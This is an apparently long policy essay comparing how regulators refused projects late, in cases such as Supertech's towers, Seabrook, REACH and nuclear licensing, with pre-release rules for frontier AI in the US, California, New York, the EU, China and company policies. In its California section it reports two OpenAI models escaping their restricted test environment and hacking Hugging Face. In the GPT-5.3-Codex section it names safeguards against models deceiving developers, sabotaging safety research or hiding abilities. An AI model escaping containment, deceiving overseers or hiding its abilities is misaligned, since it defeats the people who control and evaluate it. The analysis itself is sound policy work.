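Supertech's two towers in Noida were 32 and 29 storeys high. The company began building them in 2009 on land that residents of its neighbouring blocks expected to stay open. The towers were also too close to one of those blocks, and the residents sued. A high court ordered demolition in 2014. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2021 after finding that local officials had colluded with the builder, and the towers came down in August 2022.

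Here most of the loss fell on the builder, whose chairman put it at about ₹5 billion. Supertech had to pay for the demolition, refund buyers with 12% interest and give the neighbours' association ₹20 million. But part of the company went into insolvency five months before the demolition, which delayed some refunds. Supertech said it had settled with 652 of 711 buyers by then. A refund order protects buyers only if the builder can pay. Maradu's owners were better protected in that respect because the state paid first.

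### Similar projects that survived

These four cases show that refusal is possible, but not how often it happens or why. If we study only projects that were refused, every rule they had in common will look effective, including rules that were also in force where a project survived. A fairer method is to compare them with similar projects that nobody stopped.

Shoreham's closest match is Seabrook, a nuclear plant in New Hampshire with 140,000 people living within ten miles. Governor Michael Dukakis of neighbouring Massachusetts decided safe evacuation was impossible and refused to draft a plan, just as Suffolk County had. The NRC then changed its rules (The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up*) and voted 4–1 to consider the company's plan instead (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Adopts Utility's Seabrook Evacuation Plan*). Seabrook has run since 1990, and a federal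 appeals court upheld its full licence the following year (Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. NRC*, 1991).

The NRC licensed both plants, so its review can't explain why only one closed. The most likely explanation is that New York regulated LILCO's prices and could offer it a way out of bankruptcy, while Massachusetts had no such leverage over the New Hampshire company that led the Seabrook project.

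Sweden also held a referendum on nuclear power, in March 1980, and 58% voted for options that let the country complete its programme. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980) says the result allowed two finished reactors to start, though Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* says four were ready. Unlike Austria, Sweden already had six reactors running. That fits the idea that reliance matters more than money spent in whether a project is refused, but the two ballots asked different questions, and Swedes were not voting on whether their prime minister should resign.

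Some unapproved buildings in India have also stayed up. The Adarsh tower in Mumbai, 31 storeys high, also lacked approval under the coastal rules. The environment ministry ordered its removal in 2011 and a high court did so in 2016, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and the tower stayed up. At the Campa Cola compound, also in Mumbai, families had lived on unauthorised floors for more than 25 years. The Supreme Court ordered those floors cleared, then postponed the demolition in 2013 after residents tried to block the crews, and the floors were still standing years later. The same court, enforcing similar rules, has had some buildings demolished and left others standing. Long occupation may explain why the Campa Cola floors were spared, but people had also moved into the Maradu buildings, which were demolished.

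### Chemicals that were already on sale

Rules can also change who benefits from delay. The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on sale in the United States without review. *Chemical Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could demand test data. The EPA often needed that data to show the risks. A manufacturer could therefore benefit from knowing little about its product.

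In its first four decades under the law, the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but two years later an appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

The European Union reversed the burden. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company may not make or import a chemical in quantities of a tonne or more a year unless it has registered data about it. Existing chemicals could stay on sale until one of three deadlines:

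- November 2010 for those made or imported in the largest quantities (1,000 tonnes a year or more) and some of the most hazardous
- May 2013 for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes
- May 2018 for those between 1 and 100 tonnes.

This is a sensible way to deal with products that people already use. Companies could keep selling their chemicals in the meantime, but every company knew the date by which it had to register them or stop selling. Unlike the American deadline for e-cigarettes, the three dates didn't change. By the last one, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

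REACH fell short on the quality of the data. The EU's chemicals agency checks automatically that each file is complete, but it examines the contents of only some files. Registration does not mean that anyone has judged the chemical safe. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they had checked for the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements. Those chemicals generally stayed on sale while the agency asked for more information. The EU has since raised the share of files the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

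Congress amended the US Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, partly because of long-standing worries that the EPA lacked the power to get information (Yen and Bowers, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2021). The agency can now order tests more easily, and it must review existing chemicals and decide on each new one before it goes on sale. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had since missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals. During these delays, existing chemicals stay on the market and new ones have to wait. In 2024 the EPA banned the one kind of asbestos still imported, 35 years after its first attempt.

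### Nuclear licences before and after 1989

Shoreham and Seabrook both went through the two-step system that the Supreme Court had approved in 1961, which required one permit to build a plant and another to run it. Companies often began building before they had finished the design, and the hardest questions came up after they had spent billions. Nobody had to establish before construction whether people could evacuate Long Island, although that question could have been answered as well in 1973 as in 1983.

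In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles the site, the design and the emergency plan before major construction starts and lists the tests the finished plant must pass. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks only whether the plant has passed those tests, and opponents can get a new hearing only if they can show that the plant probably hasn't.

In January 2022 the NRC rejected the start-up Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. This little-noticed refusal is the best evidence for the reform because Oklo had not yet built the reactor. There was nothing to remove and no customer to compensate, and the company could apply again.

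The first two reactors to open under a combined licence, at Vogtle in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 without a licensing fight like Shoreham's. But they were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners abandoned two similar reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Customers had already paid roughly $2 billion towards them, under a state law that let the company charge for unfinished reactors. The reform addressed the risk that a regulator would refuse a finished plant, but a company could still abandon one before finishing it.

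Settling questions early also means settling them with less information. The NRC voted 4–1 to license Vogtle in February 2012, less than a year after the Fukushima disaster. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because the licence didn't require the company to make any safety changes that resulted from Fukushima before the reactors ran. The NRC can still impose new requirements later, but it would again be imposing them on a plant that already exists.

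### Rules that make a late refusal easier

An independent decision-maker helps only if it has real power. Supertech's opponents could go to a court that had no financial stake in the towers and could order them destroyed. Massachusetts was just as independent of Seabrook's owners, but the NRC could work around its refusal.

Permission can also expire unless it is renewed, so that the authority doesn't have to act to stop a product. The EU approves pesticides for limited periods, and in 2020 it declined to renew chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's brain development. In 2007, American campaigners asked the EPA to ban the same chemical on food. The agency's ban took effect in 2022, and an appeals court overturned it the next year. But governments don't always keep to an expiry date. Vattenfall's *The Chernobyl plant* recounts that after the Swedish referendum, parliament said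 all twelve reactors would close by 2010. Six are still running. Like India's one-time amnesties, an expiry date works only if people believe the government will keep to it.

A ban on earning money before approval puts more of the risk on investors. In News 12's *Power of the People*, a consumer advocate says LILCO kept asking for higher prices to pay for Shoreham while it was still building the plant. New Hampshire law did not let Seabrook's main owner charge customers for an unfinished plant. The law probably contributed to the 1984 decision to abandon a second reactor there, which was about a quarter built, and to the owner's bankruptcy in 1988. It didn't stop the first reactor, which was complete by then. Such a rule therefore works better for ending doubtful projects halfway than for keeping finished ones closed. Companies will also press harder for approval if they can't earn anything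 until they get it.

Regulators can require the money for removal in advance. Before Seabrook could run even low-power tests, its owners had to set aside $72.1 million for decommissioning in case it never got a full licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Approves Seabrook Tests, Pilgrim Restart* (1988). The plant did open, so that sum was never tested. Such funds have worked elsewhere, including one that paid for dismantling the Zion nuclear plant near Chicago, but they fail when the deposit is too small. From 1960 to 2024 the American government required a minimum of only $10,000 per lease from oil companies on federal land, although plugging a single well came to cost about $71,000 on average. The timing matters as much as the amount, since a company will agree to far more while it is still waiting for permission. The FDA relies on the same leverage when it requires a confirmatory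 trial to be under way before approval.

Daily penalties probably helped at Ireland's Derrybrien wind farm but failed at Turów, a Polish coal mine whose licence the government had extended without a proper environmental assessment. In September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day until it stopped mining. Poland refused to pay, and it kept mining because the mine supplied a large power station. The European Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds. The penalty stopped growing in February 2022, when Poland settled with the Czech Republic, which had brought the case. The daily penalty was more than thirty times Ireland's, but closing the mine would also have cost much more than closing the wind farm.

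Stopping work early avoids most of these difficulties, as it did at Sears Island, but only if the order stays in force until the case is decided. Maradu's council sent notices within about a year of issuing the permits. If the Kerala High Court had let those notices stand while it heard the case, the Supreme Court would probably have been deciding about building sites in 2019 rather than hundreds of people's homes.

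## What AI laws, orders and company policies require before release

Of the AI rules compared here, only China's formally let a public authority refuse a model before release. The others mostly leave the developer to test its own model and decide whether to release it.

| Rules | Due before release | Who can refuse | If testing is incomplete | Models already released | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
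| US federal order (June 2026) | Nothing compulsory | Nobody, officially | Release is allowed | Not covered | None |
| California's SB 53 | Public report by launch | Nobody | Depends on the developer's own policy | No report unless substantially modified | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Nobody | As in California | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
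| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment, report by launch | Nobody beforehand, but the Commission can order withdrawal | Full report may be 15 business days late | Have until August 2027 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's filing rules | Safety assessment and filing | The internet regulator | No public launch | No exemption | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
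| Anthropic's policy | Tests and matching safeguards | Its own leaders | Stricter safeguards if it can't rule out a danger | Included in regular risk reports | None of its own |
| OpenAI's policy | Tests and matching safeguards | Its chief executive or a board committee | Leaders may accept the remaining risk | Reviewed again after major changes | None of its own |

### America's voluntary review

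President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration forced Claude Fable 5 offline. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An unsigned draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

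The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order mentions no test for help with biological weapons or for deception. It also sets no consequence for staying out of the review or launching a model before the government finishes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

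The administration finished a more detailed framework in August but kept it private. A White House official said that the framework being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it "to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish it (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026), but it was still secret in mid-October. The White House had shown it to selected companies but not to most smaller and open-source developers, who therefore can't easily tell whether it covers them.

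Axios learned some of the contents from people who had attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This deals with one weakness of earlier outside tests, in which testers sometimes had a different version from the one customers got. But it also means the government starts its review after the company has probably planned the launch.

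### Is it really a licence?

The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a compulsory licence. Later events have made some people doubt that the review is voluntary.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Government experts kept testing the model during the limited preview, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

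Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. He points out that OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic. He objects to a president having such power without public rules, and worries that it could be used to reward friends and punish critics. He doesn't claim that the controls were necessarily wrong, and accepts that another administration might have done the same.

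Conner is right about the pressure, because a company that refused a request would have to consider the chance of spending weeks offline, regardless of the order's wording on licences. The disclaimer is also narrower than the White House official suggested. It prevents anyone from using that section of the order to create a licence, but the government based its export controls on a different power.

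But this arrangement lacks much of what makes a licence useful. A licence normally comes with published standards, a way to appeal and some assurance that the holder can go ahead. Anthropic got no such assurance for Fable 5, even though officials reportedly knew about the launch beforehand.

The informal system did delay GPT-5.6 before the public could depend on it, but whether it will do so again with another model depends on what a few officials want. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decisions.

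Congress could replace the informal power with a legal one. Conner wants it to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers, but would also override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). The bill would give the government a legal power to refuse a release, though it could change a lot before a vote.

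### The exemption for open models

The August framework exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios adds that the framework specifically prohibits using it to restrict these models after release.

The economic models recommend the opposite, which is more testing before release for open models than for hosted ones. Not restricting models that are already out makes some sense, but it doesn't justify skipping the review before release.

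There are practical arguments for the exemption. Open models were still less capable than the best closed ones in August, so they were less likely to be the first to pose a new danger. Many of the best open models also come from China, and Chinese companies have little reason to join a voluntary American review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." If people can download a similar Chinese model, delaying an American one may achieve little.

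These arguments will weaken if an American company plans to publish weights more capable than any already available. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

### California and New York

California first considered a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required outside audits before release, according to a later account by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and the following year signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

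California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, but neither document needs anyone's approval.

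The law doesn't list any tests that a developer must complete, but a developer breaks the law if it skips a test that its own policy requires before release. The developer can change that policy, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore apparently relax a rule, release a model and explain the change several weeks later, though it would still have to describe its tests honestly in the launch report.

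Models released before January 2026 need no report unless the developer substantially modifies them, as Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains. Use inside the company doesn't count as release, but large developers send summaries of its risks to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. Most of the incidents that companies must report under California's AI law involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and this one apparently met none of the law's definitions of a reportable incident. OpenAI has since asked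 California to toughen the law.

The penalty is also small. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation for any company that counts as large. If launching two weeks ahead of a rival is worth tens of millions of dollars, a $1 million fine won't deter a company even if it is certain to pay. The company might care more about being found to have broken a safety law than about the fine.

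New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban. When the act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but state officials will not be able to block a release.

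### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. The launch soon led to a dispute over what it means for a company to follow its own policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) classified the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient evidence of a dangerous ability. It treated the model as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule the danger out.

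The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had then skipped some of the safeguards its policy required for such a model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that its policy required them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

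OpenAI may have always intended this reading. But it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. When in doubt, it chose caution on the model's hacking ability but favoured release when judging its independence. The evidence may justify this, since the model reached every hacking threshold and, according to OpenAI, the indirect tests didn't show that it could work independently for long periods. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

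The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it. A company that finds its policy ambiguous can clarify it before deciding on a release, when nobody knows which reading will suit the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the original wording ambiguous.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty seems to have become public. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, the dispute shows a weakness in the law. The law makes a company's promises binding, so a company that expects enforcement has a reason to make vaguer promises.

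### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. To show that they comply, developers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice, which most of the large American developers have signed. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess a model's most serious risks and judge them acceptable before putting it on the market. The code also recommends how long outside testers should normally have. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a full report by launch, but a developer acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer must send an interim report that gives its reasons for going ahead but can leave out the full documentation of its tests.

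The 15 days let a company submit its paperwork late, but it must still finish testing before launch. A regulator that receives only the company's reasons on launch day can't easily tell whether the tests are finished. By the time the full report arrives, people may have been using the model for three weeks. That is probably early enough to withdraw a hosted model with little disruption, but much too late to withdraw an open-weight one.

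No EU authority has to approve a model before its release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. This is far more than California's limit and much more likely to exceed the profit from an early launch.

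Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. The EU's chemicals rules similarly gave manufacturers fixed dates to register products already on sale. AI developers replace their models faster than chemical companies replace their products, and many will therefore have retired these older models by then. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, eighteen months before the deadline. But open-weight models from the same period will still be in circulation.

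Under the Commission's guidelines, developers also don't have to retrain these older models where that would be impossible or disproportionately expensive, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. This is a limited form of approval after the fact. It covers only models released before a fixed date, so it gives companies no reason to rush out new ones.

### China's filing rules

In China, a company needs clearance before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials take this to include most chatbots. The rules date from August 2023. The company tests its own model and files the results with the provincial internet regulator, which checks them and passes the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The process often takes months.

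A technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Many of the questions concern forbidden political content, discrimination or privacy, so passing is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

More than 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. The regulator lists the services it has accepted but doesn't seem to list those it has rejected, so we can't calculate a rejection rate. The regulator can order an unfiled service to stop, and the rules made no exception for services that predated them.

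China's system is the only one here in which an unfinished review formally keeps a model from the public, but it has large gaps. The rules cover services offered to people in mainland China, not internal use or services sold only abroad. Publishing a model's weights doesn't generally require a filing either, so China controls its hosted chatbots more tightly than models with published weights, which can't be recalled.

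### What companies have promised

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established whether the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could. The company had ruled this out for earlier models but couldn't for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards, including filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

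This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because the company can't benefit from leaving a test unfinished. The European chemicals rules also put the burden of proof on the company. The precaution cost Anthropic some money and annoyed some users whose harmless requests it blocked, but it didn't prevent the launch.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a much narrower commitment to consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace.

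That may well be true, but it was also true in 2023. A company can easily promise to pause while the dangerous models are years away, but the promise becomes hard to keep once rivals are close behind. This is the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. SB 53 doesn't solve it, because the law binds a company only to the current version of its policy.

At OpenAI, a group of safety staff reviews each major model and recommends what to do. Under the policy OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may overrule the group. The policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones. A board committee can halt a release, a power OpenAI confirmed in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The committee is more independent than the managers who paid for the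 model, but it is still part of the company, which would lose sales if a release were halted.

These policies sometimes stop a release. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Next Web reports that the company is now rewriting its safety rules because of the July hacking incident, so how much say managers and safety staff each have may change.

### What have prior rules cost?

Developers often warn that rules like these will keep new models from the public. The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation.

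Most of these cases involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though their data end before the Commission could enforce it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how much a safety review before release delays a model.

The delays also seem to have mattered less than one would expect from the 11% figure. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a common index of AI capabilities. EU users waited for it once, when Claude 3 Opus took 71 days to reach them on Anthropic's website, though EU software developers could use it from the start. Meta accounted for a large share of the late or missing releases, with about 26% of its own affected in the EU. No company delayed or withheld a public release in the first five months of 2026. The researchers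 suggest that American national security controls may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

The method could miss some of the harm from regulation. It counts a release as late only if Americans got it first, so it would miss a delay if a European rule slowed a launch everywhere. It also can't count models that a company decided not to build. Some delays may have protected people's privacy, but the study didn't try to measure that benefit. Nothing in the study is comparable to the months of life that cancer patients would have lost by waiting for a drug, although a long delay to a model used in medicine or cyber defence could be harmful too.

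### Have similar rules worked elsewhere?

China's filing rules are closest to the combined licence for nuclear plants, since a regulator can refuse approval while there is little to remove. But the rules mostly cover the wrong things for assessing catastrophic risks. The American review is better suited to assessing them, at least for hacking, and the government showed in June that it could delay a release. But a company can't know the standard in advance, and the public can't check whether officials applied it fairly.

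The AI laws in California and New York contain almost none of the mechanisms that made refusal possible elsewhere. They don't let officials stop a launch, and their fines are too small to cancel out the profit from one. The laws do create a dated public record, which makes it easier to tell an unpublished review from an unfinished one. The Midas Project needed such documents to make its complaint.

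The EU's rules have the most in common with systems that have worked. They set a fixed deadline for old models, give an outside authority, the Commission, the power to order withdrawal, and carry penalties large enough to matter. Their weakness is that the Commission can act only after launch. It has also had its full powers for just four months. Withdrawing a model will be harder the longer it has been in use, especially because the act requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate.

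EU approvals for pesticides expire unless they are renewed, but no government covered here requires AI developers to renew permission for their models. Expiry dates might suit AI models unusually well, because testers keep finding new problems and developers replace most models within a couple of years anyway. A hosted model with twelve-month permission would go offline unless somebody showed that it was still safe, but the rule would have very little effect on models with open weights.
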